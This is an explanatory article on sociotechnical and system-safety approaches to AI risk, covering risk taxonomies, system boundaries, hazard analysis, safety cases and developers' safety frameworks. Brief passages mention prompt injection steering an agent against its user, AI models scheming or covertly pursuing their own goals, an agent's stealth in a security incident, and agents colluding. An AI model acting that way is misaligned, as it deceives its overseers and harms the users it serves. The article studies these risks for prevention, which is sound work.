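# Sociotechnical and System-Safety Approaches to AI Risk

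## Risk categories by source and the system-level alternative

Sociotechnical and system-safety approaches to AI risk are ways to study how AI could cause harm, and how to prevent it, by examining the whole system in which an AI model operates. That system includes the model, the developer that trained it, the deployer that puts it into a product or service, the people who use the product, and the rules and incentives they all work under. The approaches draw on two older fields: research on how machinery and the organisation of work affect each other, and the engineering of missiles, aircraft and other systems whose failures kill people.

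Most official documents on AI risk classify it by where the harm starts, such as someone misusing a model, the model going wrong by itself, or competition pushing everyone to cut corners. These groupings are called source-based categories.

### Sorting by source

For some years, people usually divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) kept both categories and argued for a third, structural perspective. They define misuse as people using AI unethically, most clearly when they intend harm, as with fake videos made for political disruption. Accidents are harms from systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings. The structural perspective includes harms that can occur without misuse or accidents, because a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions.

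They illustrate this with the European railways of 1914. Interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, which on one prominent interpretation helped turn a crisis into a world war. Nobody misused the railways and the trains ran as intended, though historians still argue over how much the railways mattered. The AI example is nuclear deterrence. If better data analysis let one state track another's missile submarines, the second state would have reason to escalate early in a crisis, before it lost the means to retaliate, and any war that followed might involve no AI system.

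The categories are useful because each points to people who could act and experts who could advise them. Analysts who start from misuse look at a malicious person's motives and access, and borrow from fields such as biotechnology that have long dealt with dangerous knowledge. Analysts who start from accidents turn to machine-learning engineers, who can make a system more robust or easier to inspect. The structural perspective suits cases where changing one person's behaviour would barely change the risk. The remedies in these cases are shared norms and institutions, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe want social scientists and historians involved.

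Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that analysts who consider only misuse and accident tend to stop at the last step before the harm. Their example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had deliberately switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The crash counts as an accident, but better vision software would not have prevented it.

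The labels also imply judgements about blame, and people disagree about what those judgements are. In the comments on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter placed negligent but unintended disasters somewhere between accident and misuse. Another, Rohin Shah, observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds to him as if no particular person or organisation did anything wrong. Some readers will probably interpret "structural risk" in an assessment as an excuse.

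The scheme that governments are now most likely to meet is that of the International AI Safety Report, a series that began after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. For the 2026 edition Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) sorted the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, into three categories:

- Misuse, where people deliberately use AI to cause harm: fraud and fake sexual images, manipulation, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons.
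- Malfunctions, where systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways. These run from invented facts to loss of control, a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, correct or stop an AI system in time to prevent serious harm.
- Systemic risks, which come from widespread use across society and the economy. The 2026 edition covers effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices. (In the EU's AI Act the same phrase refers to large-scale harm from general-purpose models, so the two usages do not match.)

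The edition covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It omits bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition covered.

Sorting risks by source is useful because each category relies on a different kind of evidence. Evidence on fake sexual images comes largely from incident databases and surveys. Evidence on malfunctions comes from testing, such as a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Economists use employment figures to study effects on jobs.

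Bengio and colleagues warn that the categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and some of their own examples fit more than one. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, and an AI agent that reads the page acts against its user. This is misuse by the attacker and a malfunction for the user, and Bengio and colleagues discuss it under both headings. They classify loss of control as a malfunction, but one of the three conditions they give for it is a human decision to deploy the system where it has the opportunity to do harm.

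The systemic category is also narrower than Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective of 2019, which covered both how AI changes the pressures on people and how pressures on people shape the way they build and use AI. Bengio and colleagues' systemic risks include only AI's effects on society. They discuss commercial pressure on developers separately, as an obstacle to managing risk. Under this scheme, the Uber crash would be classed as a malfunction, and its main cause would be covered in another chapter.

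### Counting risks by cause

The most thorough attempt to classify AI risks by cause is the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a database of risks drawn from existing classifications. The first version, of August 2024, held about 770 risk categories from 43 documents (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025). Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, now count 1,725 from 74 documents. They classified the 1,480 that gave enough detail by who or what causes the risk, whether on purpose, and when.

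| Question | Answer | Share of coded risks |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what acts? | An AI system | 42% |
| | People | 38% |
| | Other: the two interacting, or unclear | 21% |
| On purpose? | Intentional | 35% |
| | Unintentional | 35% |
| | Other: not specified | about 30% |
| When? | Before deployment | 13% |
| | After deployment | 62% |
| | Other: both, or not specified | 25% |

These shares describe what authors have written about. Slattery and colleagues did not try to measure how likely or severe the harms are, so the even split between people and AI systems is a weak reason to divide a safety budget in half.

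The "other" row under the first question matters most to a system-level analyst, but it is the least informative. It combines risks that arise from interactions between people and AI systems with risks whose source the original authors left vague, so it doesn't show how many come from interactions. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that assigning risks to either humans or AI is a simplification, because many risks come from the two together. They add that the taxonomies they collected rarely included any theory of such interactions.

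### Harm as a product of the whole system

A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, organisations, rules and incentives that make it work and shape its effects. The idea goes back to the Tavistock Institute in London, where Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth published a study of British coal mines in 1951. When managers mechanised the mines, they broke up small teams that had worked a coal face together. Output was disappointing, which Trist and Bamforth attributed to a poor fit between the machinery and the new organisation of work.

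System safety is the engineering discipline that prevents accidents by finding and controlling hazards across a whole system, including its people and institutions. It took shape in American missile programmes in the 1950s and 1960s. Its best-known theorist today is the engineer Nancy Leveson, and *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies her lessons to AI. The central claim is that safety is an emergent property, meaning it arises from how the parts interact and cannot be found in any one of them. An accident can therefore happen even when no part is broken.

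In system safety, a loss is an outcome that those with a stake in the system regard as unacceptable, such as a swimmer drowning in a public pool. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under the worst plausible conditions. At the pool, the hazard is that a swimmer is somewhere no lifeguard can see. On most days this does no damage, because most swimmers are fine, but a swimmer who faints there can drown. The pool's manager cannot prevent fainting but can prevent blind spots, so defining the hazard this way directs effort to the part of the problem the manager can control. Dobbe recommends drawing the boundary of the system to include conditions over which its designers have some control.

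A constraint is a condition that must hold for the system to avoid the hazard. Here, the constraint is that a lifeguard can see all of the water whenever the pool is open. The control structure describes who or what can constrain whom, and what information the controllers get back. Lifeguards constrain swimmers, the manager constrains lifeguards through the rota, and a safety inspector constrains the manager. Incident logs and complaints return information to these controllers. In this usage, "control" includes both a depth marking on the wall and a law.

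Now suppose the manager hires an inflatable obstacle course for Saturdays. The inflatable is sound, the lifeguard is watching from the usual post, and the rota meets the rule for a pool of that size. A child slips off the far side, where the inflatable blocks the lifeguard's view, and drowns. An inspector who examined each part separately would pass them all. Dobbe lists four things that a controller needs: a goal, the power to act, a way to observe the state of the system, and a model of the process it controls. The manager had the goal and the power, but the manager's model of the pool still did not include the inflatable.

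Dobbe's road example is similar. In May 2016 a Tesla using the Autopilot driver-assistance feature hit a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. American accident investigators found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path, and that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long stretches. The software had worked as designed. The investigators also faulted both drivers. System-safety analysts can accept that finding, but they also ask what made the Tesla driver's mistake so easy.

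### One case, two analyses

Suppose a man with back pain asks a chatbot what to take, and it suggests ibuprofen at the ordinary dose. He takes a blood thinner every day but does not think to mention it, and the chatbot does not ask. He takes ibuprofen for a week and ends up in hospital with internal bleeding. The suggestion would have been reasonable for most people who asked that question, but it was dangerous for him.

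An analyst who works from source-based categories takes them one at a time.

| Category | What the analyst asks | Where a remedy would go |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Did anyone intend harm, for instance by planting false medical content? | Access and security. In this case, nowhere |
| Accident or malfunction | Was the answer wrong? How often does the model give harmful answers to such questions? | Training and testing of the model |
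| Structural or systemic | Did competition hurry the deployer into launching without medical checks? Are people asking chatbots because they cannot get a doctor's appointment? | Regulation, industry-wide rules, health services |

A system-level analyst starts from the loss, a serious injury to someone who acted on the advice, and works outwards:

- What state was the system in just before he took the first tablet? He was about to act on advice that did not fit him, and nothing stood in the way. That is the hazard.
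- Who could have changed that state? The developer could train the model to ask about other medicines, the deployer could build the question into the product, and a pharmacist would have asked it at the counter.
- What did each of them assume about the others? The developer may have counted on the deployer to add medical checks, and the deployer on a line in the terms of use.
- What information came back afterwards? The hospital recorded a drug interaction. Unless somebody there knew about the chatbot and had a way to report it, neither company learned anything.
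- Which constraint was missing, and who is best placed to enforce it? One candidate is that the service suggests no medicine until it has asked what else the person takes.

Classification alone is of limited help here. In the Repository's scheme, the case is clearly unintentional and occurs after deployment, but a coder could attribute it to the AI system or to "other". The type of harm could be either false or misleading information, or overreliance and unsafe use. Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether independent users would classify new risks consistently.

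Source categories are still useful. If a model often gives harmful answers to complete and well-put questions, the developer should fix that before anyone maps the wider system, and where a criminal uses fake images for extortion, misuse is the obvious place to start. An analyst who asked all the questions in the table and connected the answers would already be some way towards a system-level analysis. The system-level method adds those connections, and above all it looks for gaps between what one party does and what another assumes. It takes time and requires information from organisations that may not want to share it. It also has no natural stopping point, since the analyst can always find another controller who might have acted.

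### The order of work

In a system-level assessment, the analyst first sets the boundary by deciding whether to assess the model or its deployment. The next decisions are which harms count as losses and who gets to choose them. The analyst can then map who controls what and look for unsafe actions. The standard tool for this is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a four-step method that finds hazards from a control structure. The map then guides testing, which has to cover the model, how people use it, and its effects on society.

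Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass deaths, very large economic damage or lasting loss of human control. Two kinds, catastrophic misuse and loss of control, need separate treatment. For misuse, analysts trace the path from a person's intention to the harm. For loss of control, they examine how an AI system and the arrangement around it could fail together.

The next steps involve institutions. Several parties will have contributed to most harms, so somebody must assign responsibility among them, using definitions in standards and law that do not always agree. Before release, a developer or regulator has to combine the system-level findings with capability thresholds, the levels of model ability at which they require stronger safeguards. After release, investigators need to examine incidents with several causes and should use their findings to correct the original map. Only then is it possible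 to judge how much system-level analysis can do, and whether it can deal with catastrophes for which there is no record of past accidents.

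## Deciding whether to assess the model or its deployment

An analyst has to set the system's boundary first, because the analysis will not examine anything outside it. Three boundaries are common for AI. The narrowest contains only the trained model. A wider one contains the application, which is the model plus its filters, interface and tools. The widest contains the deployment, which adds the people who use the application, the organisation that runs it and the rules they work under.

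"System-level" can refer to the application or to the whole deployment, and papers often don't specify which. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body of AI developers, covers "model- and system-level mitigations" such as filters and user monitoring. It leaves out risk governance and safety culture, which a system-safety engineer would treat as parts of the system.

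### Is safety a property of the model?

Misuse provides the clearest case against assessing the model alone. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, use the example of phishing, where a message tricks its reader into opening a malicious link or attachment. A good phishing email reads like an ordinary one, such as a request to open a file before a project deadline. The harmful part is the file, which the model that wrote the message cannot access. To stop a model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails, and marketing staff would lose a useful tool. Disinformation is similar, since a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of true news stories and add the misleading context later.

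Whether a request is harmful often depends on who is asking and what they will do next, and the model usually has no information about either. Any rule inside the model will therefore let some harmful requests through and block some harmless ones. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong at the places where attackers use the output. For phishing, those defences are email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can also review an account's past activity, and judging hundreds of queries together is easier than judging each one as it arrives.

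Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions. Some material, such as sexual images of children, is harmful however it is used, and developers should train models to refuse to produce it. The two at first also listed sexual images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether the subject consented. They added that many developers sensibly refuse all nude images anyway, because legitimate users lose little. Refusing to write any emails would deprive users of far too much. In practice, weighing these losses is more useful than the essay's title.

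Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model, while others belong in the application or the deployment. Choosing between them takes skill, and blanket statements that exclude either are unhelpful. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor say that training models to refuse is not useless. They mainly ask where an analyst can answer a safety question, while O'Keefe asks where a safety measure helps. A measure applied to the model can be worthwhile even if examining the model alone can't show whether its use will be safe.

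The argument from missing context was also stronger for the chatbots of 2024 than it is for AI agents. An agent that writes a phishing message, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords can see most of the context, so a developer can reasonably train it to stop. But an attacker can split the job between several accounts or models, and then the argument applies again.

### Reliability is not safety

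The problem goes beyond misuse. A component is reliable if it meets its specification at a high rate. Dobbe's first lesson from Nancy Leveson is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

A reliable component is not sufficient for a safe system because it can do its job perfectly within a harmful arrangement. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) gives the example of accurate facial recognition used by people who want to persecute a minority. A reliable component is not necessary either, because the rest of the system can compensate for its errors. Airlines use AI weather forecasts that are sometimes wrong, but crews have live measurements and training for sudden changes, so a bad forecast usually costs the airline money and seldom endangers the flight.

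Checking that a system works as intended and checking that it is safe lead to different requirements. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives the example of a self-driving car that must get into the correct lane before a turn. A safety requirement is that the car does not cross a lane boundary if this would force another driver, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or swerve by more than 2 metres per second squared. The car could meet the lane requirement on every trip and still endanger other drivers each time. Khlaaf applies the same reasoning to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human goals and values. A system that does what its makers intended can still harm people, because the intention itself may cause the harm.

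*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) distinguishes reliability, which is a rate, from a safety claim, which covers every state that the analysts foresee. It also concedes that the line between a system and its environment is hard to draw. Choosing that boundary is therefore a judgement, and analysts should record their reasons for it.

### Dobbe's case against "safe general-purpose AI"

Dobbe wrote his 2025 paper in response to the first full International AI Safety Report, published a week earlier, and objected to two definitions in its glossary. The glossary defined a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as interfaces or content filters, in an application, so users interact with the system but are not part of it. It defined the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs", though the examples that followed mentioned criminal use and high-stakes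 settings, which Dobbe saw as an opening for a broader view. An analyst who kept to these definitions would leave out training requirements, working procedures and bans on some uses.

Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. Engineers can state a safety goal only for a particular use, from which they derive requirements for each component, and a general-purpose model has no particular use. He also points to what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Software has no physical limit comparable to the strength of steel in a bridge, so developers keep adding functions until nobody understands the whole. For safety-critical work, he often prefers simpler models built for one purpose.

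The first part of this argument is sound but proves less than the word "oxymoron" suggests. If calling a model safe requires naming a use, so does calling it unsafe. Dobbe needs the claim about complexity to show that general-purpose models are dangerous in themselves, and that claim will hold for some uses more than others. A hospital choosing between a tightly constrained general model and a small purpose-built one would still have to compare the two deployments.

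Some of the critics contributed to the International AI Safety Report. Bengio and colleagues list Narayanan, Kapoor and Rismani, who has written with Dobbe on hazard analysis, as contributors to the 2026 edition. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses the narrow definition of an AI system that Dobbe criticised, word for word. Its glossary also defines validation as ensuring that the system meets the needs of "the user, developer, or society", which nobody can check by looking only at the application.

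### A better model or a better check

Some invented numbers show what the choice of boundary can hide. A service handles 10,000 medical consultations, and its model gives wrong advice in 2% of them. The number of wrong answers that reach patients is

n × e × (1 − c)

where n is the number of consultations, e is the model's error rate and c is the share of errors that a later check catches.

| Arrangement | Error rate | Share that clinicians catch | Wrong answers that reach patients |
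|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians check every answer | 2% | 95% | 10 |
| Nobody checks | 2% | 0% | 200 |
| Better model, nobody checks | 1% | 0% | 100 |
| Better model, less careful clinicians | 1% | 85% | 15 |

A model with half the error rate and no check leaves ten times as many wrong answers as the original model with a check. An unchecked model would need an error rate of 0.1% to match the checked service. An analyst who looked only at the model would miss this and rank the last two arrangements above the first.

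The last row shows how reliability and safety can conflict. Clinicians who rarely see mistakes may stop looking for them. If the model's error rate falls to 1% but clinicians catch fewer than 90% of its errors, patients are worse off than before the model improved.

The formula is also less reliable if the clinicians use another AI model to help them check, because that model may miss the same errors. Engineers call it a common mode failure when supposedly separate safeguards fail in the same way at the same time. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, warn that two models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations. The 95% figure would then have to come from a trial of the clinicians and the tool together.

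### Where the example stops holding

The example assumes that somebody runs the service and can put a clinician in it. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, cannot do this. A user can discard the filters and retrain the model to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot monitor or recall the modified model. The developer's control ends with the decision to release, so the analyst should assess the model as it would be without its safeguards.

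Narayanan and Kapoor would then ask about marginal risk, the extra risk compared with existing models and other tools. In 2024 they reported that the marginal risk of open models was low for automated searches for software flaws but substantial for sexual images made without consent. Such estimates go out of date. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes how DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. The paper also cites a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex attack system around Anthropic's coding agent in 2025.

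The example also fails for agents, but for a different reason. When an agent deletes a database or sends a payment, the output is the action, and c is zero unless something intervenes beforehand. Much more then depends on how the model tends to behave, which is a reason to examine the model closely. The deployment still matters because it determines which accounts the agent can reach, how much it can spend and which steps need approval. Many interacting agents can also miscoordinate or collude in ways that, as Goemans and colleagues point out, no test of a single model can assess.

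Some harm could also come before there is a product to assess. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) criticized many proposed AI policies for failing to confront the technical and strategic realities of building powerful AI safely. A developer that uses a new model to write its own code has already deployed it internally, and an assessment that begins only at public launch would miss that use.

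### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid, Jia and Habli, who work on the safety of autonomous systems at the University of York, divide safety work into upstream and downstream. Upstream safety covers what a developer does to a general-purpose model: testing its abilities, attacking it to find weaknesses, retraining it and adding safeguards. Downstream safety is traditional engineering for a particular use. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on its force because it may touch frail people who move unpredictably. If the same robot works in a factory, the most important control may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff come near.

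The two traditions also differ on what counts as good evidence. In some industries the target is less than one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation, while attempts to get round a model's safeguards have succeeded at rates in the tens of percent. McDermid and colleagues say this looks very far from acceptable, but that whether it is acceptable depends on the context of use, which upstream frameworks largely leave out.

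One proposal is for upstream teams to tell downstream teams how a model tends to fail, so that downstream teams can work out what each failure would mean in their setting. One known weakness is distributional shift, where conditions in use differ from those in the training data. If a self-driving car is trained in France and sold in Germany, the downstream team would ask whether the road signs differ, whether the same sign means the same thing, and whether it is the same size, since size affects the distance at which the car can detect it.

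A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the process industries, makes such questions systematic. Its guide words prompt the team to consider something missing, something present that should not be, too much of something, or the wrong thing. For the chatbot that suggested ibuprofen to a man on blood thinners, "missing" would lead the team to notice that the chatbot never asked about other medicines. McDermid and colleagues consider adapting HAZOP to general-purpose models an open research problem. Teams now do most of this work by hand, which is too slow for models that change every few months.

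Some dangers are better assessed in the model than in each deployment. Aviation engineers treat engine bursts as a special case because the debris can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once. McDermid and colleagues compare these bursts to the abilities covered by developers' capability thresholds, such as automating cyberattacks. These abilities could cause harm through many applications, so it would make little sense for each deployer to discover them separately.

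The York group proposes linking the levels with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies this to both narrow and general-purpose AI, and weighs safety alongside concerns such as privacy and equity.

### Stating where the system may operate

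An operational design domain is the stated set of conditions under which a system is meant to operate and is argued to be safe. The idea comes from self-driving cars, where the domain might be a highway in clear weather. Khlaaf proposes extending it to other AI systems, with each domain specifying the application, the people involved, the routes by which data enters and the system acts, the protected groups it might affect and the assets at stake. General-purpose models have no such domain, and Khlaaf argues that the number of possible uses makes their risks impossible to evaluate. Khlaaf would require a separate risk assessment for each intended use, much as aviation regulators certify particular aircraft designs rather than vehicles in general.

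A hypothetical case shows the value of stating a system's operating domain. Suppose several of a company's driverless taxis drive onto a freeway section that a road crew has closed. The company replies that its cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. That may be true, but a good average over all roads does not show that the cars can handle a closed freeway. If the domain lists freeways and city streets separately, a regulator can withdraw permission for freeways and leave the city service running, without having to decide whether the cars are safe in general.

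The case also shows that a domain needs to be defined in detail. A domain of "freeways" would have included freeways with closed lanes, the situation that caused the trouble. Chatbot use outside the domain is harder to detect. A car can detect that it has left the freeway, but a chatbot that recognises a question about medicine often cannot tell whether the person is writing a novel or about to swallow a tablet. A deployer who defines a domain for a chatbot also needs some way to notice when people have left it.

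### Safety evidence for a component

The automotive standard ISO 26262 allows a supplier to analyse a part as a "safety element out of context", without knowing which vehicle it will go into. McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult in practice, for example with a flat electric motor that one of them advised on. A car might have a motor for each wheel, one for each front wheel plus one on the rear axle, or motors only at the rear. The supplier has to analyse all of these arrangements, which is more complex than analysing one real car, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

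*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) tried out the idea on an invented company, RobotCorp, whose robots work beside people. The company wanted an AI coding agent, built on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5, to write software for its robots. Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that its models were unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing their own goals. The paper tried to reuse this case as part of RobotCorp's safety case.

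The case did not transfer well to RobotCorp. It covered only use inside Google and relied on Google DeepMind's own oversight of its agents, which RobotCorp would not be buying. Reviewers took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, but RobotCorp wanted to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million. Several objections to the original argument also remained unanswered.

The team responded by limiting the agent to product developers and extending the system boundary to include code monitoring and the robots' own defences against bad code. They also changed the decision from whether to deploy to whether to invest in better controls and evidence. The trial used a fictional company and one borrowed safety case, and the team had no real evidence that the new controls would work. The trial is still a useful demonstration that a claim about a model can depend on its developer's surroundings.

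Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers supply three things with a model: the conditions under which a safety claim holds, including what the customer must do; the known ways the model fails or could be attacked; and test results that customers can use to design their own controls. The best component case would argue that the model cannot cause the harm in any setting. They expect such arguments to fail for the most capable models, given the stealth an OpenAI agent showed in a 2026 security incident.

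### Abilities that come from outside the model

Model-level assessment also assumes that a model's abilities are largely settled when training ends. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, describe three ways people can add to them afterwards. One is to use more computing power while the model works on an answer. With such a technique, a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, performed on par with o3-mini, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI. Another is to build software around a model that gives it tools or coordinates several copies. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with tools such as a code browser and a debugger, and became the first AI agent of its kind to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. The third is to supply something the developer's testers never had, such as classified data.

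These additions cost little compared with training, and others can copy a method once it is published. A developer can test the obvious combinations before release but cannot foresee every combination. Goemans and colleagues say that developers are therefore increasingly asking what someone with given resources could get from the model within a given time. They also want developers to repeat their tests after release, when outsiders find new techniques.

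They consider the objection that the underlying model still limits what added software can do, and that many of the striking results used leading models. They accept that the model remains important, but answer that more people can reach a dangerous level of ability even if the maximum does not rise. They do not propose the same scrutiny for every application, because most add little to the model's abilities. A company whose added software does make the model much more capable is best placed to take on at least some of the risk management.

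### Tests for choosing the boundary

Manheim argues in *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* that nobody can verify a system as safe without a standard that it could fail. Engineers can test a metal rod because they know the load, the temperature and the time it has to withstand, and the same rod may pass for one use and fail for another. As a commenter pointed out, the rod is equally strong whether or not a standard exists, but without one the engineer has no good grounds for relying on it. An analyst should therefore begin by naming a use, or a class of uses, and a result that would count as failure. Five questions then help to set the boundary.

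- Could the model recognise the harmful request from its content? If so, a refusal built into the model may work. If harmful and harmless requests look alike, the boundary should include the place where the harm happens.
- What stands between the output and the harm? If it is a person or a filter, the analyst should include it and measure how much it catches. If there is nothing, the analyst should look at what the system has permission to do.
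- Can users remove the safeguards? If so, the developer should assess the model without them before release.
- Could the same ability cause harm through many applications, or before any product exists? If so, the developer needs to assess the model itself, including its use by the developer's own staff.
- What would make the finding out of date? A new model version, a new tool or a new group of users might each do so.

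An assessment may need more than one boundary. A hospital that buys an AI assistant needs the developer's evidence about the model and its own study of how staff use it. For RobotCorp, the team recorded what was inside the system and what they relied on without checking, such as the model as supplied. The safety claim covered three months, and if the model changed, the case had to be checked again before the agent could resume adding code to RobotCorp's products.

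## Choosing which harms count and who chooses them

RobotCorp and the safety case the team borrowed set very different limits on losses. A $50 million failure caused by faulty code would have been unacceptable to the company but too small to count as severe harm in the safety case.

If an analyst leaves a loss off the list, nobody looks for the hazards that could lead to it. Defining losses as what stakeholders find unacceptable also leaves open who counts as a stakeholder and who speaks for people absent from the analysis.

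### The dispute over who sets the agenda

In their 2023 *Science* article *AI safety on whose terms?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, argued that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety could not resolve critical questions. They noted that AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on large models. Lazar and Nelson argued that only a sociotechnical approach could limit both current and potential dangers. In November 2023, Lazar helped run Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), which brought safety researchers together with researchers on fairness, accountability and ethics.

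In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues looked at where the field's priorities come from. They describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They say it grew out of effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions) and the study of threats to humanity's survival. They examined four ways members build the community and its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. Members then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, where they continue to influence the debate about harm.

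This helps explain why some losses get so much attention, but it cannot show that the attention is undeserved, because a small, well-funded group can still be right. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says that policymakers should listen to experts on the social aspects of AI at least as much as to technical experts. An analyst can follow that advice without first settling the argument about human extinction.

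Critics also question the evidence for extinction risk. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Their finding is a good reason to distrust the probabilities in those papers, but a weaker reason to leave extinction off a list of losses. Analysts list an outcome because it is unacceptable, and only later consider how, and how easily, it could happen.

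In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue for a pluralistic field. They worry that tying AI safety to existential risk will exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt the extinction argument against safety measures in general. They reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, and found that much of the work dealt with ordinary engineering problems. The largest group of papers was about noisy or unusual data.

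The search terms strongly influenced that result. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh looked for papers on AI whose titles, abstracts or keywords contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" brings in many papers on noisy data. They also left out web forums and most preprints, where researchers publish much of the work on extreme risks, and their search ended in November 2023. The review is good evidence that a broad tradition of safety research exists, but it doesn't show how large that tradition is compared with work on catastrophe.

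*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by philosophical argument. It argues that the field should include every effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and that people should judge each effort on its merits. On this view, a research team may still specialise, but it has no grounds for saying that bias or privacy is not a safety matter.

### How developers' lists took shape

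A safety framework is a developer's published document that sets its risk categories, capability thresholds and safeguards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) compares the twelve that existed in December 2025, including the harms they cover.

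| What the framework covers | Frameworks, out of 12 | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 | All except Cohere's |
| Cyberattack | 10 | All except Naver's and Cohere's (Cohere's covers malware) |
| Automated AI research, autonomy or loss of control | 8 | All except those of Meta, G42, Cohere and NVIDIA |
| Manipulation of people | 2 | Google DeepMind, NVIDIA |
| Discrimination | 2 | Cohere, NVIDIA |
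| Child sexual exploitation | 1 | Cohere |

Companies borrowed from each other. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) acknowledges that Meta's framework partly inspired its criteria for choosing categories, and that one of its reporting procedures parallels Anthropic's. Agreement between the twelve documents is therefore weaker evidence than twelve independent judgements would be. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the companies' thresholds as ad hoc, with limited justification.

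Most entries in the table are abilities rather than losses. "Cyberattack," for example, is something a model might help with, and the resulting loss might be a city without electricity. An analyst can identify such losses by asking what each ability might lead to, but this method misses the many losses that don't require a dangerous ability. The chatbot that suggested ibuprofen to a man on blood thinners was using an ability that nobody would think of restricting.

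Fixed categories can also miss unknown risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the companies' commitments, and most companies were near zero on identifying previously unknown risks. None scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The commitments often used words such as "severe" instead of criteria that an outsider could measure.

OpenAI is more explicit than most about how it chooses. It closely tracks a category of risk only if there is a plausible path to the harm, the relevant ability can be measured, and the harm would be severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and new harm as harm that nobody could have caused with the tools of 2021. An internal group of leaders makes recommendations, senior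 management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI consults academics, outside specialists, industry bodies and the US government where it thinks this appropriate. OpenAI's framework does not mention asking users or the people whom its products affect.

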